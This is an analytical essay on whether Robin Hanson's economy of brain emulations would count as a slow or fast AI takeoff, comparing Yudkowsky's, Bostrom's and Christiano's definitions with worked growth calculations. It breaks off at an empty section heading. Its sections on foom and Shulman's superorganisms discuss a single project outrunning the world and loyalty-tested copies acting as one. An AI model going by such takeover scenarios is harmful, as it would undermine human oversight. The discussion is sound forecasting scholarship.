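# Would explosive growth from human-level minds be a slow or a fast takeoff?

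## An economy run by copied human minds

*Takeoff* is the passage from a world run by human minds to one that machine minds have transformed. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence have long argued over whether it would be slow or fast, but some mean how quickly the abilities of minds would rise, and others mean how quickly the world economy would grow. The difference hardly matters in many forecasts, since abilities and output shoot up together. It matters a great deal in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), in which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, works out what society would look like if computer models of particular human brains did nearly all the work. World output in that society doubles about once a month, while the workers' abilities stay close to the range that humans already show.

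### What an em is

Hanson calls such a model an *em*, short for emulation. To make one, technicians would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record what its cells are like and how they connect, then write software in which signals pass between cells as they do in that brain. If the model is accurate enough, it responds to what it sees and hears much as the original person would. It has that person's memories, skills and temperament, and one could talk with it and persuade it to take a job. The first scans would destroy the brain. Most ems would have no physical body and would work and spend their leisure in virtual reality.

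The builders could copy a brain without knowing how it produces thought, just as someone can photocopy a page of Hungarian without being able to read it. But that ignorance would also limit how much they could change the copies. Hanson expects a modest set of useful tweaks to em minds and no redesign, so the workers in his scenario stay near the human range.

Ems change the economy because they are data, so anyone with spare hardware can copy one. The copy starts with the original's past and skills, and the two then lead separate lives. A firm that needs a thousand programmers can train one very good programmer and copy her 999 times. Since nobody would pay to copy a mediocre worker when an excellent one costs the same, Hanson expects most ems to descend from about a thousand humans with the ability and drive of Olympic medallists or heads of state. He also expects much of the work to be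 done by what he calls spurs, which are copies created at the start of a working day that end, or retire to a much slower life, when the task is done.

Ems can also run at different speeds. An em with twice the computing power experiences twice as much in the same time. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He estimates that the typical worker runs at a thousand times human speed, and calls such an em a kilo-em. In one hour of clock time, the time biological humans live by, a kilo-em experiences about six weeks of subjective time. It finishes a twelve-hour working day in 43 seconds of clock time.

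Hanson counts it as a myth that this speed explains the economy's fast growth. If cost rises in step with speed, a kilo-em does the work of a thousand ems at human speed and needs about as much hardware as all of them together. Speed helps with coordination, so bosses and programmers run faster than the rest, but it does not make labour cheaper.

### The baseline

Copying keeps em wages close to the cost of running an em. If a job paid far more than that, someone would make another copy to do it for less, until the margin was nearly gone. Hanson estimates that once employers can choose among about a thousand scanned humans, with about a thousand useful tweaks available, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it cancels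 any gain in income. Most humans before the industrial era lived on wages like these. Ems would escape the hunger and sickness those people faced, though Hanson expects them to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day.

Billions of ems, perhaps trillions, would live in a few hot, very dense cities. A billion kilo-ems would do as much work as a trillion people at human speed, more than a hundred times the present human population. Growth would come mostly from adding more ems. Invention would continue but matter less than it does today, when richer countries depend on better methods to raise output per worker. If the number of ems doubled, total output could double even while output per em stayed flat.

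Hanson expects this era to last only a year or two of calendar time, followed by something stranger that he does not try to describe. He bases the estimate on a pattern he sees in history, in which the economy doubled seven to ten times in each era before the next one began. Ten doublings of a month each take less than a year and multiply output about a thousand times. If nearly all of that growth came from added ems, a population of a billion would grow to a trillion, which is roughly the range of his guesses about their number. A kilo-em that lived through the whole era would remember a thousand years or more of it. Biological humans would no longer earn wages and would live off their investments at some distance from the em cities.

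### Why a month

Factories can make machines quickly, but workers take about twenty years to raise and train, and extra machines are of little use without someone to run them. By a textbook rule of thumb, machines and buildings account for about a third of production, so doubling them with the same workforce raises output by only about 26%, while doubling the workforce as well doubles output. Ems remove this obstacle because a new worker is a copied mind running on hardware, which factories can make as fast as anything else. Hanson considers this the main reason an em economy would grow faster than the present one, ahead of stronger competition and the larger role of computers.

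The economy's growth rate therefore depends on how fast factories can reproduce themselves. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's review of the book on Slate Star Codex, Hanson estimates that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to make a mass of machines of the same quality, variety and value as those they contain. He also extrapolates from past growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years since industry took over. The shift to farming sped up growth about 250 times, and the shift to industry about 67 times. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

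The agreement between two such different methods is reassuring, but neither is strong on its own. The historical pattern rests on two jumps, and nobody has a well-tested explanation for their size. The factory estimate is stronger because it describes what existing plants do, but it covers only machine shops and leaves open whether mines and power stations could grow as fast. The same passage mentions old designs for nearly complete self-replicating systems that would have needed six to twelve months to copy themselves. An economy growing at that rate would double once or twice a year, which is still 15 to 30 times faster than today's. Hanson, however, thinks further innovation could shorten the doubling time to a week or even a day. The one-month estimate is a round number from the middle of this wide range.

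### What monthly doubling means

Doubling times are easier to compare than growth rates, but they hide how large the differences are. If output doubles every *T* years, then over *t* years it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/*T*. With a doubling time of 15 years this gives 2 to the power of 1/15 for a single year, or growth of about 4.7%. With a doubling time of one month it gives 2 to the power of 12, so that output at the end of the year is 4,096 times what it was at the start. Here is the same sum for each of Hanson's eras:

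| Way of life | Output doubles in about | Growth over one year | Time to grow 4,096 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 3 million years |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 0.07% | 12,000 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 180 years |
| Ems | 1 month | 4,096 times | 1 year |

An em economy that doubled every month would grow in one year by the same factor as an industrial economy doubling every 15 years would have grown since the 1840s. It would grow about 2.3% a day, roughly what a healthy rich country grows in a year. On any given date, at least half of its productive capacity would be less than a month old.

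These figures are in clock time. The same growth would look slow to a kilo-em, which lives through about 83 years in a month.

### How seriously to take it

Hanson presents all of this as uncertain. In another passage quoted on Slate Star Codex, he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% without that condition. The lower figure also has to cover worlds in which ems never come, or come too late to matter. Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. Alexander doubted in 2016 that ems would come first, pointing out that engineers built cars without first learning to imitate muscle, and power plants without copying the chemistry of the cell.

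Bryan Caplan, an economist who calls Hanson a brilliant thinker, rejects the growth forecast itself. He wrote on Econlib in June 2016 that the world economy will never double in a year, much less in a month, whatever happens with AI. He argued that there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence such an extraordinary claim requires. Caplan did not say which bottleneck would bind. One reader replied that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that a monthly doubling of these seemed perfectly reasonable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what piece of infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year. That is a fair question, but it bears more on physical limits than on political ones, where Caplan's doubts are harder to answer.

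Brain emulation has so far got about as far as the fruit fly. The largest whole-brain wiring map to date, which the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced in September in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A wiring map is also only a start on a working mind. The model fly in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) walks, grooms and feeds in a simulated world, but its neurons are heavily simplified, it largely lacks learning, and its makers chose by hand how its brain signals should move its body. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) put the largest human tissue sample with a synapse-level map at about one cubic millimetre, and they estimate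 that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

If ems arrived anyway, someone who met one, slowed down to conversational speed, would find a gifted and very hard-working person, about as able as the human who was scanned and with many of the same blind spots. Nothing in the conversation would suggest that the world had changed radically. Yet the economy would double in a month and be about four thousand times its original size after a year, with the same kind of minds still doing all the work. The question is whether to call that a slow takeoff or a fast one.

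## Takeoff as growth in what minds can do

The people who first argued about takeoff mostly asked how long machines would take to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and they assumed that the economy would follow. The best-known definitions based on ability come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and they lead to very different answers about whether an economy of copied humans would be a slow or a fast takeoff.

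### Foom

Yudkowsky calls a very fast takeoff *foom*. In this scenario, a single AI system improves its own design, the improved system finds further improvements, and it soon outstrips the rest of the world combined. Hanson disputed this with him online in late 2008, and MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky helped found, later published the exchange as a book.

Hanson compared the coming change to the arrival of humans, farming and industry, because growth had jumped each time. Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that anyone who puts self-improving AI in the same category as farming has nearly settled the question already. He focused on whether the designer itself improves. Natural selection designed cats, which did nothing to make natural selection work better. Scientists have built on one another's discoveries for centuries, but with brains much like those of the first farmers.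 An AI that could rewrite its own source code would be both the designer and the thing designed. Yudkowsky compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, and self-improvement to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered. He thought a self-improving AI would either stall, if it was too weak to improve itself much, or "go foom", becoming far more capable very quickly. Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's view as an AI going from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world in a few days.

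Ems barely change the mind that does the designing. A firm that copies an engineer a million times gets a million engineers with the same brain. Running them faster gets more done in a day but doesn't improve the brain. Yudkowsky classed ems as modified humans rather than AI. He also wrote that he was trying to measure how quickly information gets better optimised, "not production or growth rates". By that standard, the em economy could double every month for a year without a takeoff.

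Foom involves both self-improvement and one system leaving everybody else behind. A project with only human-level minds might conceivably do the second too, if copies of those minds worked together well enough.

### Bostrom's clock

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long a machine takes to get from human-level ability to what he calls strong superintelligence. He defines the starting point as the general ability of a representative adult in a developed country, and the end point as a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A takeoff is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Bostrom chose these ranges according to how long people would have to react. Because he defined both points by the abilities of people in his own day, the end point stays the same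 as the population of minds grows.

He also distinguishes three ways in which a system could be superintelligent:

- A *speed* superintelligence can do everything that a human mind can do, but faster by several factors of ten.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of anything existing today.
- A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom suggests picturing a gap as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

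Hanson's typical worker, a kilo-em that runs at 1,000 times human speed, already counts as a speed superintelligence. Bostrom's simplest example of one is a brain emulation on fast hardware, which at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A kilo-em would take ten times as long. An em could therefore become superintelligent in this sense as soon as someone gave it a thousand times the usual computing power, though its ideas would be no better. But the takeoff would have barely begun, because a kilo-em does the work of 1,000 people and Bostrom's takeoff ends far beyond the work of 8 billion.

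Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in every 10 billion is born a scientist of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom counts this civilisation as a collective superintelligence even though its people are only loosely connected, but he says a 50% rise in world population would fall far short of the threshold. An em population that doubled every month would grow by 50% in about eighteen days, so it would not stay below the threshold for long.

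The cleverest em is about as clever as the cleverest person whose brain was scanned, and making more copies does not change that. So if takeoff means growth in the quality of individual minds, ems do not produce a takeoff.

Bostrom's timetable for takeoff ends when machines exceed the *combined* intellect of humanity. A large enough number of human-level minds can do this, as can a smaller number of faster ones. One of his examples of a moderate takeoff is cheap emulations flooding the labour market over a period of years.

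### Thirteen months and twenty-three months

If the number and speed of ems count in full toward what they can do, we can calculate how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose that ems do as much work as 1 million people at human speed, or 1 million human-equivalents, and that this amount doubles every month. After *n* months they do the work of 1 million × 2 to the power of *n* people. After 13 months they do the work of 8.2 billion people, about one for every person alive, and after 23 months that of 8.4 trillion, roughly a thousand times humanity. This is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

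These figures count human-equivalents, so the number of minds involved is smaller. Eight billion human-equivalents are only 8 million kilo-ems, about as many as there are people in New York City.

Bostrom never says how many times humanity's combined intellect a system must reach to be vastly beyond it, and the factor of a thousand is only a guess. It makes less difference than one might expect. With a factor of a hundred the climb takes 20 months, and with a factor of a million it takes 33. The starting point is just as forgiving. If the clock starts with a single em at human speed, which is closer to what Bostrom had in mind, the climb to a thousand times humanity takes 43 months. The doubling time matters far more:

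| Em work doubles every | Ems match humanity after | Ems reach 1,000 times humanity after | On Bostrom's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 13 days | 23 days | Fast |
| Week | 3 months | 5 months | Moderate |
| Month | 13 months | 23 months | Moderate |
| Three months | 3¼ years | 5¾ years | Moderate |
| Year | 13 years | 23 years | Slow |

Hanson's historical pattern gave a range from three weeks to three months, all of which falls in the moderate class.

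The calculation has a flaw, because it needs 23 doublings and Hanson expects the whole em era to last about ten. Some of the doublings would have to happen earlier, while growth was still speeding up and each one took longer than a month. But the first ems could multiply faster than the economy as a whole, because they could take over existing computers. A couple of years is a fair guess, and several years would not be surprising.

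In Bostrom's equation for the pace of a takeoff, the rate at which intelligence rises equals *optimisation power*, the skilled effort that goes into raising it, divided by *recalcitrance*, how strongly the system resists improvement. If a system spends all its intelligence *I* on its own growth and its recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and *I* grows exponentially with a doubling time of 0.69*k*. The em economy fits this if *I* is the number of human-equivalents, since ems build the hardware on which more ems run. A doubling time of one month makes *k* about 1.44 months.

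To show how a takeoff could run faster than this, Bostrom describes a case where recalcitrance falls as the system grows. At first the system doubles every 18 months through outside effort alone. Once its own contribution overtakes that of its human designers, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, the system grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and at 18 months it would reach infinity if physical limits did not intervene. An em economy that doubled every month would grow a thousandfold in ten months, and Bostrom's hypothetical system would overtake it only in the last few minutes before the 18-month mark. Monthly doubling of ordinary minds is thus fast even compared with a textbook intelligence explosion, although it does not speed up.

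A contributor to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the book, found Bostrom's case for faster takeoffs weak. The contributor argued that the spare computers and ready-made data a new AI might exploit would boost it once but would not keep it growing. This objection applies less to ems, who would make their own hardware as they went.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has published a measure that counts copies explicitly. It covers the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate all of them. To meet the test for a task, an AI must be able to do it and there must be enough copies to replace everyone who does it now. The report's simulations give a median of about three years between the two points. One good em could already learn nearly any human job, so ems would only need to become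 more numerous. To go from replacing a fifth of human mental work to replacing all of it, they would have to multiply by five, which takes about ten weeks at one doubling a month. This endpoint is much nearer than Bostrom's, since it requires only that machines match human workers.

### Whether adding workers adds intelligence

These calculations all assume that a thousand workers are a thousand times as intelligent as one. That is reasonable for work that people can divide up, but doubtful for much other work. *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a large company can design every part of a smartphone at once or sell coffee in thousands of places, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have. Bostrom similarly doubts that an office full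 of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*. He suspects that some problems would defeat any number of ordinary humans, because the parts depend on one another too closely to be solved or checked separately.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, one participant reported having counted significant advances on four different lists. Advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so the total had stayed roughly level. The participant blamed organisation, since a field has only so much attention to give and most papers go unread. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a sheet of the material and a few wires,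 while a publishable result some years later required a stack of layers so clean and exactly placed that it was "insanely hard" to build. The same researcher added that if the number of scientists made no difference, the world could cut science back to its size in the 1700s and lose nothing, which is hard to believe. The count is one person's tally and doesn't show which explanation is right, but it makes it hard to assume that a thousand times as many researchers would make a thousand times as many discoveries.

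Ems would have two advantages over a crowd of average physicists. Firms would copy the best people they could scan, and the copies could think faster than humans, which helps when the thinking has to be done in sequence. Einstein spent about eight years getting from his first idea for general relativity to the finished theory. A kilo-em with the same gifts would live through eight years in three days. It could also read a thousand times as many papers in a year as a human can, which loosens the limit on attention.

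Copying minds doesn't add variety, though. MegaEarth's 700,000 Einsteins would be different people with different hunches, whereas 700,000 copies of one physicist in an em economy would start with the same hunches and blind spots and differ only as their experiences diverged. Hanson expects most ems to descend from about a thousand people, so their starting points would vary less than those of the people at a good university.

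Diminishing returns would lengthen this timetable. Suppose, as a rough model, that a group's joint ability rises only with the square root of its size, so that a hundred times the workers have ten times the ability. Ems would still match humanity after 13 months, when the numbers were equal. To be a thousand times as able, they would need a million times as many workers. That takes 20 further doublings, so they would reach that level after 33 months instead of 23. With a cube root it would take 43 months. Either way the takeoff remains moderate. Very steep diminishing returns could keep ems from ever becoming a thousand times as able as humanity, especially if the em era ended after a year or two, as Hanson expects. But if his highest guess for the population is right and there are eventually a trillion kilo-ems, they would do 125,000 times the work of humanity and be about 350 times as able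 even under the square-root rule.

So a weaker form of the premise holds for tasks that many people can share or that one person could finish given enough time, but the premise fails for problems that need a better kind of mind, no matter how many copies there are.

### Superorganisms

Copies might also work together better than people do, which would push the estimate the other way. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members were willing to be deleted to further the group's aims.

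People tire, get bored and lose their thread, so their best hours are far better than their average ones. A superorganism could save an em at its peak, start a new copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for any job that takes less than about an hour. Gains from training could build on each other, because the group could put thousands or millions of copies of one em through different courses of education, keep the copy that did best, and use it as the starting point for the next round.

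Trust may be the largest advantage. The group could test copies of an em in staged situations and inspect its software until it knew what the em was loyal to. It could then run any number of copies with those loyalties and replace them before experience changed their values. Unlike the staff of any human firm or army so far, these workers could be trusted to keep trade secrets and honour agreements without courts or police. Since wages in an em economy would be close to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid other ems for the computers they needed to run.

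Some people might agree to sacrifice themselves for a copy that already exists. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He admits that the survey didn't ask about sacrifice for an existing copy. But because copying is easy, a superorganism needs only a few willing people to start from, so the doubters matter less.

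The boost to productivity would change the timetable very little. Hanson already assumes that short-lived spurs do much of the work, so his economy includes some of the gain from freshness. If the rest amounted to a factor of four, it would equal two months of growth. Fresh copies are also best at short tasks, and inventing general relativity was a long one. Shulman suggests saving new copies after an em has learned what a longer job requires, which would help, though someone would still have to come up with the idea. The training experiments might in time produce better thinkers than any human, but how far that could go is a separate question. The superorganism mainly adds the possibility that a very large number of ems might act as one.

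### Why no single project pulls ahead

If they did, the em economy would start to look like a foom. Hanson addressed this in a post titled *Emulations Go Foom* during the 2008 debate. He could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rival teams to be working along similar lines and to catch up soon after one succeeded. He doubted the leading project would be much more than a year ahead. Its first ems would be expensive, and while its engineers worked to make them cheaper, other teams would learn from leaks. Once ems cost less than some profession's wages, the project would start selling them, because the revenue would be too large to resist. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept them. Hanson expected the winners to become extremely rich and thought a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but no more than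 that.

A year's lead is worrying because, at one doubling a month, it amounts to a factor of 4,096. Hanson's defenders can answer that the lead would come early, when ems were still expensive and the economy had not yet sped up. They can add that the leader would be selling to the rest of the world, which would then grow faster too. This is plausible, but it depends on the leader choosing to sell.

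Shulman doubted that it would. In comments on Hanson's post, he imagined a project that scanned a few experts who shared its aims, copied them into millions of researchers and bought up much of the world's computing hardware. He thought no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he modelled how quickly it could improve. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on emulation software, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then *s* grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* rises as *s* does. If efficiency rises in proportion to past research, the workforce doubles at regular intervals, which are shorter the more hardware the project has. If efficiency rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, and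 if it rises faster, each takes less time.

Nobody knows which of these would hold, so we can't settle the matter with the equation. Hanson expected engineers to improve efficiency by several factors of ten easily and then to run into much harder problems. Even three factors of ten would be about ten doublings, and a single project that gained them quickly would suddenly have a thousand times as many workers. That is the closest ems could come to a foom, and the workers would still be human-level minds.

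Hanson also doubted that copies of the same person would be loyal enough to hold a strong cartel together. He wrote that firms would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and that twins quarrel and ideologues split into factions. Shulman answered that regularly resetting the copies to a saved state would stop their values from drifting apart. Hanson later replied to the superorganism paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*, where he treated it as support for a belief he did not share, that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

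I find it hard to call this dispute for either side on the evidence, but it matters less than it might for Hanson's scenario.

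## Takeoff as faster doubling of output

A group's intelligence is hard to measure, but the things it makes have prices. Some writers therefore define takeoff by world output, the market value of everything the world produces in a year, rather than by intelligence. Some of them call a takeoff fast if output ends up growing quickly, and an em economy that doubles every month is clearly fast in that sense. Others mean that growth speeds up suddenly, so for them the answer depends on the *ramp*, the years in which growth climbs from today's rate to monthly doubling.

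### How earlier eras gave way

Hanson worked out his growth eras in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000. He started from figures by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had inferred the ancient world's output from its population. Until a few centuries ago most people lived close to subsistence, so output was roughly proportional to population. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 estimates covering two million years. He then looked for a simple curve that fit them closely.

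A single curve of ever-accelerating growth missed the estimates of output by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. A sum of four exponential curves, each with its own fixed doubling time, missed them by 1.8%. The sum has more numbers to adjust, so it was bound to fit somewhat better. Its forecasts are a better test. When Hanson fitted the same kind of sum to the data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version of the model did worse, predicting a 22-fold rise. David Roodman, who later modelled the same history in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, credits Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over so long a span.

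The changes from one era to the next have two things in common. Each took much less time than output had needed to double in the old era, and each doubled the growth rate between six and eight times. To count doublings of the growth rate, divide the old doubling time by the new one and ask what power of 2 that is. Hanson gave rough lengths for the two past changes in a magazine article of 2008, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

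| Change | Output doubled every | Then every | Growth speeds up | Doublings of the growth rate | The change took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 250,000 years | 1,000 years | 250 times | 8 | a few thousand years |
| Farming to industry | 1,000 years | 15 years | 67 times | 6 | a few centuries |
| Industry to ems | 15 years | 1 month | 180 times | 7.5 | about five years (Hanson's guess) |

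The em economy fits neatly between the two earlier cases, but this is weak support for it, because Hanson used the same pattern to arrive at the one-month figure. The five-year figure is also a guess, since the pattern implies only that the change should take much less than 15 years.

Hanson also found that the shift to farming was sharp and the shift to industry gradual, a difference that matters for ems. He combined the output of the old way of life, *x*, with that of the new one, *y*, in the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the two outputs simply add up. If *a* is larger, the new way replaces the old one and the switch is abrupt. If *a* is smaller, each makes the other more productive, and growth rises gently over a long time. The best fit gave an *a* of 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land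 and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry, and industry gave farms better tools.

The formula gave an odd estimate of 6.3 years for the industrial era's true doubling time, with the economy still only partway to that rate and the new mode overtaking the old in about 2020. Nothing like that has happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* put the current doubling time of world output at about 25 years. The contrast between a sharp change and a smooth one is easier to believe than the exact numbers.

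### Christiano's test

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based only on how growth speeds up. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling. A takeoff is fast if output doubles within a year without an earlier four-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), which applies the test to history, takes "before" to mean that the four-year doubling must finish by the time the one-year doubling starts. The calculations below use the same definition.

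Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about four times as fast as in Hanson's industrial era. A slow takeoff therefore includes several years in which growth is far faster than any the modern world has known, but not yet extreme. Christiano expects this stage because engineers who can build something remarkable could probably have built a slightly worse but still very valuable version a little earlier. He thinks AI that makes output grow by 50% a year will probably arrive some years before AI that makes it grow by 100% a year. His example of a fast takeoff is growth that goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without a period of 30% growth in between.

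The test does not depend on the final speed of growth. An economy that ends up doubling every month can still count as a slow takeoff if it first grew at a slower pace for long enough. Even in Christiano's "slow" world, things happen "incomprehensibly quickly". According to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he has compared it to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took 250 years, a takeoff at that speed would last 2.5 to 25 years. Hanson's five-year ramp fits in this range but fails the test.

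It is also possible that output never doubles within a year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff", a third outcome beside slow and fast. Bryan Caplan would fall into this category, since he thinks the world economy will never double in a year. He and Hanson disagree about whether there would be a takeoff at all, which the test does not address.

### A ramp of five years

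Suppose the growth rate rises over five years from one doubling every 15 years to one doubling every month, increasing by the same proportion each year. That is a 180-fold rise, so the rate must multiply by 180^(1/5), or about 2.83, each year.

Let *m* be the number of times faster than today that output is growing. At the start of the ramp *m* is 1, after one year it is 2.83, after two years it is 8, and at the end it is 180. To find how many times output doubles between two dates in the ramp, we add up the growth over that stretch, and this comes to 0.064 times the increase in *m*. (The 0.064 is 5 divided by 15 × ln 180.)

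Output doubles in the coming year when 0.064 × (2.83*m* − *m*) = 1, which gives an *m* of about 8.5. The ramp reaches that point after 2.1 years, when the first one-year doubling starts.

The four years before that consist of 1.9 years of ordinary growth, which add 1.9 ÷ 15 = 0.13 of a doubling, and 2.1 years of ramp, which add 0.064 × (8.5 − 1) = 0.48. The total is 0.61 of a doubling, so output grew by a factor of 1.5. It grew no more than that in any earlier four-year stretch, because growth was slower then. The takeoff is therefore fast, since the test for a slow one requires output to double in four years.

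There is a quicker way to see where the dividing line falls. If the growth rate doubles every year, each year contains twice as much growth as the year before. When output first doubles within one year, the four preceding years supplied 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a doubling, which add up to 15/16. That is just short of what the test demands. The growth rate therefore has to double slightly less than once a year for the takeoff to be slow. Hanson's ramp needs 7.5 doublings of the growth rate in five years, which is one and a half a year. At the pace the test allows, they would take nearly eight years:

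| Length of ramp | First one-year doubling starts after | Output growth in the four years before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.0 years | 1.3 times | Fast |
| 5 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 times | Fast |
| 7 years | 3.1 years | 1.8 times | Fast |
| 8 years | 3.6 years | 2.0 times | Slow, just |
| 10 years | 4.7 years | 2.4 times | Slow |
| 15 years | 7.3 years | 3.5 times | Slow |

In all six cases the economy ends up doubling every month. An economy that took eleven years to reach weekly doubling would also count as slow. One that took two years to reach yearly doubling, and then kept doubling yearly, would count as fast, though it would grow a twelfth as fast as Hanson's em economy.

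Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if the next change of era were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal, and might grow a million-fold in two more years. He added that a change like the shift to farming would be more sudden. In the more gradual case, if the growth rate rose by the same proportion each year for those first three years, output would have grown about 1.8 times in the four years before the first annual doubling, just short of the doubling that would count as a slow takeoff.

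The verdict also depends on the test's use of four years and one year. Dividing both by four gives a version in which output must double over a complete year before it first doubles within three months. The five-year ramp passes this version easily. Output completes a one-year doubling about 3.1 years in, and its first three-month doubling starts only at 3.8 years. The ramp is abrupt compared with today's economy, but it climbs smoothly once growth is under way. Christiano's choice of years makes sense for asking how much warning people would get, since governments and companies commonly plan in years. But it makes the answer for ems depend on a three-year difference between Hanson's guess and the dividing line. Hanson's guess is based on two past cases and is too imprecise to support a firm answer.

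### A small sector that doubles every month

In the ramp, the whole economy gradually speeds up together. Hanson suggests instead that a new sector grows at its own fast pace inside the old economy, long before anybody can see its effect on the total. Scientific journals may be an example. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Output later doubled at the same pace as the journals.

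Suppose ems start out producing 0.1% of world output and double their production every month, while everything else goes on doubling every 15 years. With world output at the start set to 100, the first year looks like this:

| Month | Ems produce | Everyone else produces | World output | Share of ems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 101.1 | 101.9 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 6.4 | 102.2 | 108.6 | 6% |
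| 8 | 25.6 | 103.0 | 128.6 | 20% |
| 10 | 102.4 | 103.8 | 206.2 | 50% |
| 12 | 409.6 | 104.6 | 514.2 | 80% |

The ems need to grow about a thousandfold to match the rest of the economy, which takes ten monthly doublings (2^10 = 1,024). By then world output has doubled, so the first one-year doubling is already under way at month 0. Growth in the four years before it was almost entirely ordinary, which raises output only 1.2 times. The takeoff is therefore fast, by a much wider margin than in the ramp.

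Starting with a smaller sector would not change this. If the ems had already been doubling every month before they reached 0.1% of world output, the first one-year doubling would have started about two months sooner, when they produced around 0.02%. The four years before that would look just as ordinary.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes the same point about AI in general. If AI's output grows steadily but faster than the rest of the economy, it makes up little of the total until shortly before it dominates, so gradual progress looks sudden in the output figures. Christiano replied by calculating how fast the new sector must grow for this to happen. Suppose that the old economy produces a constant 1, while the new sector produces *s* and grows by a factor of *r* every year. The total will double over the next year if 1 + *rs* = 2(1 + *s*), which gives *s* = 1/(*r* − 2). Four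 years earlier the new sector was negligible and the total was about 1, so output has since grown by a factor of 1 + *s*. That is a doubling only if *s* is at least 1, which requires *r* to be 3 or less.

A sector that triples its output every year is therefore on the line between slow and fast takeoff. If the old economy also keeps growing at its usual rate, the line rises to a factor of about 3.4 a year, or one doubling every seven months. Ems who doubled their output every month would multiply it by 4,096 a year, far above the line. Hanson mentions old designs for self-replicating factories that would have copied themselves in six to twelve months, a range that falls on both sides of the line. If hardware production held ems to that pace, their takeoff could well count as slow.

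When Christiano proposed the test, he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%. In his reply he raised this to between 40% and 50%, but he put nearly all of that probability on cases close to the dividing line. Ems who doubled every month from the start would be far from that line.

### Whether ems would add to the economy or replace it

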